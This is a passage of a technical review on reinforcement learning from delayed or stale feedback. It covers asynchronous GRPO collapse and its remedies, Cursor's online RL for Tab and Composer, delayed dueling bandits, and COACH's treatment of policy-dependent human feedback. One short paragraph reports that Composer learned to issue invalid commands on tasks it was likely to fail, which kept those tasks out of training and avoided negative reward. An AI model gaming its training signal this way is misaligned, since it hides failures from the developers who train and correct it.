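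Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness plain GRPO can withstand. They trained two Llama models, of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems, and a program scored each answer 1 or 0. One copy of the policy wrote the answers while another learned from them, and the system refreshed the first copy from the second every $S$ updates.

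The researchers crossed three synchronization intervals with four constant learning rates and kept everything else the same. They counted a run as collapsed when its average reward suddenly and severely dropped. Both models gave the same results, shown here as the number of updates before collapse:

| Learning rate η | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
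| S = 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| S = 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product $S\eta$. Every run with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Further runs of the larger model at $S = 32$ narrowed the boundary to between $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. So a developer who doubles the interval between refreshes has to roughly halve the learning rate.

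The time of collapse, however, is the same for every interval that collapsed within a given column of the table. It is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the number of updates before collapse multiplied by $\eta$ is always $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

A lower learning rate may therefore only postpone the collapse. At $S = 32$, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Until then, the reward can rise on both the training and test problems, so a developer who stopped at update 300 would conclude that the lower rate had solved the problem. With the rate reduced by another fifth, to $8 \times 10^{-8}$, the run was still stable after about 1,400 updates. It would have collapsed at about update 400 if this reduction had only delayed the collapse in proportion, as the earlier one did.

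The timing rule also held for Qwen3-8B, a larger model from a different family, which the researchers trained on other problems at $S = 16$. It collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates, so its budget was $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, twice that of the Llama models. It was stable for about 800 updates at the lowest rate.

The match between these numbers is less exact than it looks, because the researchers could observe a collapse only when the writing copy was refreshed. The run that failed at update 32 with $S = 32$ could have gone wrong at any point before then. They calculated that the Llama results fit any budget between $2.88 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. They ran most settings only once, though three repeats of the larger Llama model at $S = 32$ all collapsed at the same refreshes.

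### What the toy explains

In the reply-length example the delay was constant, but here it rises from zero to $S - 1$ updates and then drops back to zero. If the assistant in that example measures its average length only at each refresh and uses that number for the next $S$ updates, each cycle multiplies the error by $1 - S\eta a$. The error shrinks to zero if $S\eta a$ is below 2, so stability again depends on the product of the interval and the learning rate. With $S = 11$, when the oldest measurement is ten updates old, the limit on $\eta a$ is 0.18, slightly higher than the 0.15 for a constant delay of ten.

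The example doesn't explain the fixed budget, however. An unstable thermostat or reply length swings back and forth, whereas Song and colleagues propose that a collapsing language model keeps drifting in one direction. In their model, old data can reinforce the policy's most recent movement, and this feedback sustains itself once $S\eta$ is large enough. The optimiser takes steps of similar size however strong the signal is, so the distance the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. The policy collapses once it has moved too far from its starting point for the training objective to guide it reliably.

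Song and colleagues prove only part of this. They derive an upper limit on the error that stale data introduces, and the limit grows with $S\eta$. But they assume that the error reinforces the drift. Their calculations show that one part of GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation, can reinforce the drift on problems the model usually gets wrong and oppose the drift on problems it usually gets right. They list measurements that would test the explanation but haven't carried them out.

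Xu and colleagues' results don't fit the timing rule. They trained a smaller Qwen3 model on answers that were 8, 16 or 32 updates old, and it collapsed at around updates 220, 150 and 130 respectively. Staler answers led to earlier collapse, whereas staleness didn't affect the timing in Song and colleagues' experiments. The two results may be compatible, because Song and colleagues expect a shared budget only once the drift has reached full speed. Until someone tests this, a budget measured in one training setup is an unreliable guide to the budget in another.

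### Changing the update

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate until $S\eta$ is safely below the boundary, but that slows learning. Several other methods are designed to make the updates safer without lowering the learning rate.

Xu and colleagues noticed that successive updates usually point in nearly unrelated directions when the data is fresh, but begin to line up before a collapse when it is stale. Their method, GAC, measures this alignment as the cosine between successive gradients, where a gradient is the direction in which the objective improves fastest. The cosine is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. When it exceeds the lower of two thresholds, GAC shrinks the part of the new gradient that points in the same direction as the previous one. If the lower threshold were 0.1 and the cosine 0.4, GAC would keep a quarter of that part and leave the rest of the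 gradient unchanged. When the cosine exceeds the higher threshold, GAC skips the update.

At a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B trained with GAC averaged 53.7% on seven mathematics tests. The same model scored 53.8% with fresh data and 48.0% with plain GRPO on stale data. The three other models in the study also came within half a percentage point of their scores with fresh data.

GAC depends on a rise in the cosine as a warning sign, but that rise can come late. In Xu and colleagues' run with a staleness of 16, the cosine rose about 70 updates before the collapse. But when Song and colleagues trained close to the stability boundary, the cosine fell to the level of a healthy run and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped.

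Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the instability to a few old replies with very large importance ratios. Suppose four replies have ratios of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 4.0. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the ratios divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 2.1, so the four replies count for about as much as two equally weighted ones. Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. They report stable training on data 128 updates old.

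Group-mass capping, the method of He and colleagues, limits a group's average ratio. In the same example, the average is 1.5, so with a cap of 1.2 the method multiplies all four ratios by 0.8. The reply with a ratio of 4.0 still counts for more than the others, and the group pushes the policy in the same direction but less strongly. TIC-GRPO, an earlier method, would drop that reply.

He and colleagues also prove how quickly their method converges. For a fixed cap, the average squared size of the gradient after $N$ updates is at most of the order

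$$\frac{1}{\eta N} + \eta + \eta^4\,\overline{\tau}_4$$

where $\overline{\tau}_4$ is the average of the fourth power of the delay. The fourth power means that a few very late replies can weigh heavily. If one reply in 100 is 100 updates old and the rest are fresh, the bound is the same as if every reply were 32 updates old. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual training may suffer less.

When the answers it learned from were always 128 updates old, a small Qwen3 model scored 59.0% on a mathematics test with group-mass capping, 55.4% with TIC-GRPO and 35.3% with plain GRPO. He and colleagues then simulated a system in which longer answers arrived later, with an average delay of about 140 updates for Qwen3-8B. Group-mass capping averaged 59.6% over six tests, TIC-GRPO 58.0%, VCPO 43.6%, plain GRPO 36.1% and GAC 35.6%.

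So GAC nearly eliminated the harm from staleness at 16 updates but made no useful difference at about 140. The developers of a rival method ran the second test and may not have found the best settings for GAC. Even so, a remedy that works at one level of staleness needs to be tested again at much higher levels.

Not every method degrades as data ages. The method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* scored between 46.3% and 46.6% at every interval from 8 to 128 updates. However, its writing copy was synced with the learner at the end of each interval, so the data was on average only about half as old as the interval's length.

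### Discarding the oldest replies

Replies become stale while the model writes them and while they wait for the trainer. A system can prevent some of this waiting. In the asynchronous runs of Li and colleagues, machines generated replies faster than the trainer could use them, so a queue formed. Each update made every queued reply one version older, and the queue did not speed up training.

Their method, PACE, discards the surplus. If 150 replies are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to discard a third. It chooses which replies to discard using a score that counts waiting time in full but may discount writing time. To set the discount, it checks how much the newer policy's probabilities have changed for the part of the reply already written. Long replies often belong to hard problems, so discarding replies purely by age would tilt the training data towards easy problems.

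On six mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 41.3% with PACE, 36.3% with unfiltered asynchronous training and 41.1% with synchronous training. An update with PACE took 28 seconds, two more than without filtering. When Li and colleagues left waiting time out of the score and ranked replies only by their discounted writing time, the average was 36.2%, no better than without filtering. These averages come from each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 updates, so they would not show a later collapse.

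### From checked answers to human judgements

Much of this applies to human feedback, because the mismatch comes from the replies, regardless of who scores them. *OR Else* (2026) describes GRPO with scores from a reward model, and the importance ratios work the same way. The advice to set the synchronization interval and the learning rate together should therefore carry over, but the specific numbers probably won't, since even the two model families in Song and colleagues' experiments had different budgets. Xu and colleagues say they have not yet tested GAC on instruction-following.

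Human judgements also go out of date, whereas a program that marks mathematics answers would still give a correct answer the same mark 128 updates later. Suppose users approved of a long reply in week four, and the assistant learns from it in week six, when they prefer short ones. The importance ratio corrects for how often the current policy would write that reply, but it leaves the reply's score unchanged. A ratio of 0.5 halves the update and a ratio of 2 doubles it, but in both cases the update still favours long replies. A refitted reward model could rescore the stored reply, provided that it was trained on enough recent comparisons to reflect the new preference.

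Discarding old data is also more wasteful when people have produced the judgements, and it can distort what the policy learns. Dropping replies that take too long favours short ones, as He and colleagues warn. Jackson and colleagues describe a related problem with Cursor's coding model, Composer. Cursor used to leave out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor solved this by counting invalid commands as failures.

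The biggest difference is the length of the delay. At 28 seconds per update, feedback that takes an hour is about 128 updates old when it arrives, which is at the upper end of the range most of these experiments tested. Feedback that takes a week would be more than 21,000 updates old. A trainer that relies on people's responses usually can't keep updating at full speed while it waits for them.

### Waiting for fresh feedback

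Cursor chose to wait. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

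$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

It therefore pays to show a suggestion only when programmers would accept it more than a quarter of the time.

Tab's training method uses the suggestions that users saw, and their responses, to estimate the best direction for an update. The estimate is unbiased only if the suggestions came from the policy being updated. After one update, all the stored suggestions come from the previous version. Cursor therefore releases the new version to its users and collects their responses before it updates again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours, which allows at most 16 updates a day.

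The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). This is good evidence that people's everyday responses can improve a model. But Cursor reports no comparison with a model trained on older responses, so it's unclear how much the fresh data contributed.

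For Composer, Jackson and colleagues give another reason to wait. Users' responses are noisy, so each update needs a large batch even when the data is fresh. The researchers expect stale data to make training harder still and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

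Waiting for feedback works for Tab because programmers accept or ignore a suggestion almost at once. Waiting is harder with longer tasks, although Jackson and colleagues expect clearer feedback on those because users will be judging a finished result. If some users take a day to respond, Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle or update the model before all the judgements are in. Updating early would favour tasks people can judge quickly, which are likely to be the easy ones.

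## Choosing actions while judgements are still pending

If an assistant shows a new pair of replies every second, and users take ten minutes to pick the better one, about 600 pairs are waiting to be judged at any time. Even if preferences never change, the assistant needs a rule for choosing what to show next before those judgements arrive, and for handling the unjudged pairs.

### Bandits and duels

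Theorists study such choices as bandit problems, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and receives a reward. It has to try unfamiliar options to find out how good they are, but it receives less reward whenever it picks a poor one. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and finds out only which one won.

Suppose the assistant can write in three styles, and style A beats B in 70% of comparisons and C in 60%. In *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, Yi, Kang and Li (2024) define an option's shortfall as the best option's win rate against it minus one half, so the shortfall is 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The regret of a round is the average shortfall of the two options shown, which is 0.15 for B with C and zero for A with itself. A good learner shows poor options less and less often, so its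 total regret grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$.

### What delay costs when nothing else changes

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) finds that delay adds to the regret when rewards follow fixed probabilities, and multiplies it when rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round.

For fixed probabilities, they start with any algorithm designed for immediate feedback and keep a queue of verdicts for each option. When the algorithm picks an option that has a verdict in its queue, it learns from that verdict at once. Otherwise, the system keeps showing the option until a verdict on it arrives. It doesn't matter which showing the verdict came from, because the probabilities are the same every time. The extra regret is at most

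$$\sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the shortfall of option $i$ and $G_i$ is the largest number of verdicts on it that are ever outstanding at once. With a delay of 600 rounds, an option with a shortfall of 0.2 adds at most 120, whether the learner runs for ten thousand rounds or ten million.

For rewards that can change arbitrarily, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its verdict before it acts again. A delay of $D$ rounds requires $D+1$ copies, each of which handles $T/(D+1)$ rounds. If a single copy's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the total is

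$$(D+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{D+1}} = \sqrt{(D+1)\,T}$$

A delay of 99 rounds therefore makes the regret ten times as large, however long the learner runs.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that delay must multiply regret for bandits. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, later reached the best possible rate, which is $\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{DT\log K}$ for $K$ options, $T$ rounds and a constant delay $D$. Delay now adds a separate term, but that term still grows with $T$. It need not grow with $T$ when the reward probabilities are fixed, because an old verdict is then as informative as a new one. If rewards change every $D+1$ rounds, however, each verdict describes rewards that no longer apply. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) gives a single algorithm with guarantees in both the fixed and adversarial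 settings. Drifting human preferences lie somewhere between fixed rewards and rewards that change this often.

The loss from delay also depends on what the learner does while it waits. The popular UCB method always picks the option with the highest plausible reward. It tends to repeat the same choice until feedback arrives, so it can waste about $D$ rounds on each of $K$ options. Successive elimination instead cycles through the remaining options and drops any that are clearly worse. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proved that, for successive elimination, the extra loss from delay is proportional to $D$ and does not grow with $K$. In the paper's simulation with 20 options, UCB did better when feedback was immediate, but successive elimination overtook it at a delay of about 200 rounds.

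A chatbot has too many possible replies to test each one. A linear model like TAMER's scores each reply from its $d$ features, so a verdict on one reply is also evidence about others. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2022), in *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited*, studied a family of models that includes the logistic curve used by Bradley–Terry. Their algorithm leaves an action out of its estimates until the feedback arrives. They proved that delay adds regret of order $d^{3/2}$ times the average delay, whereas in earlier guarantees the added regret grew with $T$. For ordinary linear bandits, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, removed the factor of $d^{3/2}$, provided that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome.

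Delivering verdicts in batches need not increase regret much either. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) nearly matches the best regret bounds for one-at-a-time feedback with a number of batches proportional to $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons. For a million comparisons, $\log T$ is about 14. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) reports almost the same performance as one-at-a-time learning on several real-world datasets with about $\log T$ batches. With fewer batches, the guaranteed regret is higher.

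### Weighting verdicts by their chance of arriving

In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to duels between options described by features. Their learner waits at most $M$ rounds for each verdict and ignores any that come later. They assume the learner knows $\rho$, the probability that a verdict arrives within this window.

In each round, the learner fits a reward model to the past duels and picks the option with the highest predicted reward. To choose an opponent, it adds a bonus to each option's predicted reward and picks the one with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options that differ from the first in ways the learner has rarely compared, so the duel is more likely to be informative. The learner records the features of both options immediately, without waiting for the verdict.

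The new part is how the learner fits the reward model. Let $y_s$ be 1 if the first option won duel $s$ and 0 if it lost, and let $p_s$ be the win probability that the model predicts. Wang and colleagues minimise

$$-\sum_s \Big[\omega_s y_s \log p_s + (1-\omega_s y_s)\log(1-p_s)\Big]$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the model's parameters from growing too large. The weight $\omega_s$ is $1/\rho$ if the verdict has arrived within the window and 0 otherwise. This is called inverse-probability weighting, because each verdict that arrives also stands in for some that didn't.

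Suppose the first option wins 70 of 100 duels, and each verdict, win or loss, arrives in time with probability $\rho = 0.8$. On average, the learner receives 56 wins and 24 losses, and 20 verdicts are missing. Counting the missing verdicts as losses gives a win rate of 0.56. Weighting each win by 1/0.8 = 1.25 turns 56 wins into 70, which restores the true rate of 0.7.

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of the order

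$$\frac{M}{\rho}\, d\sqrt{T}$$

leaving out logarithms and a constant that depends on how lopsided the duels can be. They prove a similar bound for a version with a neural network, where a measure of the problem's complexity replaces $d$.

Here the window multiplies the whole regret, even though preferences are fixed. Suppose each pending verdict has a 1% chance of arriving in any given round, so the average delay is 100 rounds. Nearly every verdict arrives within a window of 1,000 rounds, which gives $M/\rho \approx 1{,}000$. With a window of one round, only 1% arrive in time, but $M/\rho$ falls to 100. A developer who took the bound literally and chose the window to minimise it would therefore use one round and discard 99% of the feedback.

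The multiplication is probably a weakness of the proof. At any moment, the latest $M$ verdicts may be pending, and Wang and colleagues allow each one to distort the estimate by the same fixed amount, however much data the learner already has. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of window for single options, but lets the distortion shrink as data accumulates. In its bound, the window contributes a separate term of order $(Md/\rho)\log T$, which soon becomes small beside $\sqrt{T}$. The same step seems to apply to duels too.

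The upper bound's dependence on $\rho$ may also be too pessimistic. Yi and colleagues prove that some dueling problems have unavoidable regret proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. If a quarter of the verdicts arrive, this is a factor of 2, while the upper bound has a factor of 4, and nobody has shown which factor is correct.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 20 options per round, 20 features and random delays. They also used it to find good prompts for a language model on 29 tasks, with 500 candidate prompts for each. A prompt's reward was its accuracy on 50 held-out examples, so the rewards didn't come from human opinion. They compared the method with one learner that left out pending duels and another that filled them in with the current model's predictions. Their weighting method had the lowest regret in both tests, though they show this only as curves.

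### What the weighting gains

The result is surprising because leaving out the duels with missing verdicts also works in the example. The learner has 56 wins among 80 verdicts, or 0.7. As long as lateness is unrelated to who won, the verdicts that arrive are a fair sample of all verdicts.

Leaving them out is also more precise. For a true win rate $\mu$ and $n$ duels, the variances of the two estimates are approximately

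$$\text{weighting: } \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\mu}{\rho} - \mu^2\right), \qquad \text{leaving out: } \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\rho}$$

With a win rate of $\mu = 0.7$ and a fraction $\rho = 0.8$ of verdicts arriving, the variance of the estimate is $0.385/n$ with weighting and $0.2625/n$ when missing duels are left out, so weighting needs about 47% more duels for the same precision. Weighting also requires the correct value of $\rho$, while leaving out missing duels doesn't. If the developer believes that 60% of verdicts arrive when 80% do, weighting gives an estimated win rate of 0.56/0.6, or about 0.93, instead of 0.7.

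Wang and colleagues credit their results to the removal of bias, but there may be another cause. They use the weight $1/\rho$ even for duels that are still inside the window. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and only 40% of the verdicts on recent duels have arrived, a true win rate of 0.7 is estimated as 0.7 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.35. The first option in each duel is the learner's current favourite, so pending verdicts temporarily count against it. This may have made the learner try alternatives more often, which could have helped in these tests. An experiment that gave both learners the same amount of exploration would settle the question.

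Weighting is necessary when people report only one kind of verdict. Vernade and colleagues describe online shops that learn when a customer buys something but not when a customer decides against it. In the example, the shop would see 56 wins and 44 silent cases, made up of 30 losses and 14 wins that haven't arrived in time. If it left out the silent cases, every remaining case would be a win. Dividing the 56 wins by 0.8, the fraction of wins that arrive in time, gives the correct total of 70.

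Yi and colleagues study this problem in duels. For example, a shopper is looking at product A while the shop suggests product B at the side of the page. Until the shopper clicks on B, the shop can't tell whether they prefer A or haven't decided yet. Their first method, RUCB-Delay, corrects each duel by the chance that feedback would have arrived by now, so a recent duel gets a larger correction than an old one. In the case above, it would divide by 0.4 instead of 0.8 and recover the true rate of 0.7.

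RUCB-Delay requires the full distribution of delays, but a second method, MRR-DB-Delay, requires only the average delay. It repeats each duel often enough that pending judgements can't distort the averages much, then eliminates the options that are clearly worse. Delay again adds a term to the guarantee, of order $K^2$ times the average delay for $K$ options.

Yi and colleagues simulated both methods on six preference datasets, including people's choices among 16 kinds of sushi and the results of tennis matches, with an average delay of 100 rounds. RUCB-Delay had the lowest regret on every dataset except tennis. An uncorrected version, which treated each pending verdict as a loss for the first option, did not settle on the best option in any dataset. This is strong evidence against counting pending verdicts as losses, but not against leaving out pending duels, which Yi and colleagues didn't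 test.

### When the verdict affects its own speed

Both remedies rely on wins and losses arriving equally fast. Suppose an assistant compares a new style of reply with the old one. Users who dislike the new style may complain at once, while those who like it keep working and answer later, if at all. The table shows what happens in 100 duels if the new style wins 70 or 60 of them.

| Wins for the new style | Wins received | Losses received | Missing duels left out | Wins weighted by 1/ρ | Missing duels all losses / all wins |
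|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, equal speed | 56 | 24 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| 70, losses faster | 50 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.70 |
| 60, losses much faster | 30 | 40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.30 / 0.60 |

In the last row, both methods pick the wrong style. More duels won't help, because the verdicts that arrive in time remain a biased sample.

Differences in how strongly people feel can cause this bias even if nobody is annoyed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that people tend to choose faster when they have a clear preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to learn from fewer comparisons by treating a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. But if 70 people slightly prefer the new style and 30 strongly prefer the old one, the 30 will tend to answer first. A learner with a short window would overestimate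 how many people prefer the old style.

Lancewicki and colleagues avoid the bias by calculating each option's average twice, first counting every missing reward as the lowest possible and then as the highest. They eliminate an option only if its highest average is below another option's lowest, after allowing for chance. The last column of the table shows the same method applied to duels. In the last row, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.60, so the learner keeps both styles and waits.

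The paper's experiment compared its cautious method with UCB and ordinary successive elimination, using three options over 60,000 rounds. Good results for the best option and bad results for the others arrived 5,000 rounds late. The cautious method had lower regret than UCB. Ordinary successive elimination, which had performed well when delays didn't depend on the results, permanently discarded the best option.

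Caution makes the slowest verdicts matter more. When a verdict's speed is unrelated to its content, the reward lost to delay depends roughly on how long half of the verdicts take to arrive. When the two are related, and the best option's average reward is 0.2 higher than the next best, Lancewicki and colleagues' guarantee depends on how long 95% take to arrive. Yi and colleagues cite data from the advertising company Criteo in which half of the responses arrived within 24 hours, but 13% took more than two weeks. For a company with similar delays, the wait that determines the loss could therefore grow from a day to more than two weeks.

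Delay is harder to handle when options are described by features. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that, when delay depends on the outcome, the reward lost to delay in a linear bandit grows with the square root of the number of features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss can be about ten times as large with 100 features as with one. The learner estimates each option's value partly from verdicts on other options, so one missing verdict makes many estimates uncertain.

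If some users never answer, waiting can't close the gap between the best and worst cases for a win rate. When a fifth of the verdicts are permanently missing, that gap stays at 0.2 however many duels the learner runs. A developer could narrow it by following up with a random sample of the silent users and asking which reply they preferred.

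## Feedback that changes because the learner improves

People teaching a beginner often judge the same behaviour differently because the beginner has improved. They praise a clumsy first attempt, and a week later they expect at least that much. Their feedback on the same action changes even though they still want the same thing. A learner that estimates how often people prefer one option to another usually assumes that their judgements of the same behaviour will stay the same over time.

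### Rising standards

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of teaching a dog to touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the trainer rewards the dog for approaching the wall. Once the dog does that reliably, the trainer saves the larger rewards for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up. Knox and colleagues conjectured that people would train software in the same way, which would make their feedback "a moving target". They recommended learning algorithms that give more weight to recent feedback, as TAMER's does.

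Knox and Stone had little evidence that feedback changes because the learner improves, and they acknowledged in their TAMER paper that they hadn't tested it. Their main example was Cobot, a program in an online chat world that learned from its users' reactions. Cobot received less and less feedback even as it learned what people liked, but its users may simply have lost interest.

Feedback can also increase as the learner improves. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, using the mouse to send rewards and punishments. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. In interviews, participants said they gave more once they realised it was helping. They took a while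 to realise this because Sophie's algorithm showed little sign of learning until it restarted after a failure.

Many participants also stopped attaching rewards to particular objects when this made no difference. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to encourage Sophie to use it next. About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most people were already giving more praise than punishment in the first quarter, before Sophie was doing well, so the amount of praise is a poor measure of how well a learner is doing.

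### The same step after different histories

To distinguish rising standards from boredom, researchers need to show people the same action after different histories. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues did this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (harsh punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

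The dog ignored the feedback and followed a script. In the first two attempts, some participants saw it walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a detour that avoided them but wasn't the shortest route, and some saw it take the best route. In the third and last attempt, every participant saw the detour. The table shows how participants rated the first step of that attempt.

| First two attempts | Last attempt by comparison | Mean rating | Median rating |
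|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | Better | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Everyone had watched the same number of attempts, so boredom can't explain the difference. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent and argue that it resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats such feedback as an advantage instead of a reward.

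The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy than that it follows the advantage. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage of the step is zero, but people still punished the dog. They punished it at least as much as the dog that had got worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. People may have been comparing the dog both with its own past behaviour and with the route they wanted.

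### How praise fades to zero

Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its current policy. Let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose. The advantage is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose a robot should stay still when it sees a ball, but sometimes moves forward. Staying is worth 1 and moving is worth 0. If the robot stays with probability $p$, the expected value is $V = p$, so the advantage is $1-p$ for staying and $-p$ for moving.

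| Probability of staying | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback for staying | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Feedback for moving | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Average feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the robot masters the right action, the trainer praises it less and criticizes mistakes more strongly. The average feedback is zero at every stage, so a developer who used it to track progress would see no improvement.

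With three actions, feedback on one of them can change sign. In a case that MacGlashan and colleagues describe, one action is bad, one is mediocre and one is best. Say they are worth 0, 1 and 2. While the agent nearly always picks the bad action, the mediocre one has an advantage of about 1 and earns praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the best action, the mediocre one's advantage drops to about −1.

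### Turning feedback into a policy update

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It adjusts the policy directly from the feedback and doesn't need a reward model. The derivation starts from a standard result about $\rho$, the total reward a policy can expect. If $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits situation $s$, the direction in which $\rho$ rises fastest is

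$$\nabla\rho = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\, Q(s,a)$$

The agent can't try every action in every situation, but it can use the ones it happens to take. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi(a|s)$ turns the inner sum into an average over those actions:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\,Q(s,a)$$

Subtracting $V(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$ leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and $V(s)$ is the same for every action. The advantage can therefore replace $Q$. If the trainer's feedback $f$ equals the advantage on average, each action gives an unbiased estimate of the best direction, and the update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

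$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, f\, \frac{\nabla\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

In GRPO, a program subtracts the average reward. COACH assumes that the trainer has already made a similar subtraction.

For the robot and the ball, let $\theta$ be the log-odds of staying. The fraction in the update is then $1-p$ when the robot stays and $-p$ when it moves. The average change per action is

$$\eta\left[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\right] = \eta\, p(1-p)$$

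This is always positive and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1, so the policy settles on staying, but progress slows near the end. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an even start, the robot needs about 250 actions to reach 95% and about 1,080 to reach 99%.

### How a fixed reward leads to unlearning

A learner that treats feedback as a fixed reward interprets weaker praise as evidence that the action is worse than it had estimated. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They first trained it to stay when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large reward. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it only once for staying, it moved forward.

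Suppose the reward model predicts 3 for staying and 2 for moving, and the single press is worth 1. If the update closes 60% of the gap between 3 and 1, the prediction for staying falls to 1.8, which is below the prediction for moving. With COACH, the same press would make the robot more likely to stay.

Fading praise causes unlearning only if another action still has a high estimate from earlier. In the two-action example, the feedback for moving was never positive, so a learner that remembered it would still prefer staying. The cylinder training left a high estimate here, and early praise for the mediocre action would do the same in the three-action example.

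MacGlashan and colleagues also compared three learners in a small grid world where a program gave feedback equal to the exact advantage. COACH did best. In 29% of its runs, a simplified TAMER failed to reach the goal in any of 100 attempts. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up future rewards, was still doing badly after 100 attempts in 14% of its runs. But when the program gave fixed praise for each correct action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

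These results need some caution because the simplified TAMER, as the paper describes it, added up its feedback instead of fitting a prediction to it. Praise could then never lower an estimate, so its failures must have had a different cause from the robot's unlearning. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports a later grid-world test with advantage feedback in which Q-learning did well and TAMER still struggled.

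### The eligibility trace

To cope with sparse and late presses, COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of recent policy gradients in which older ones count for less:

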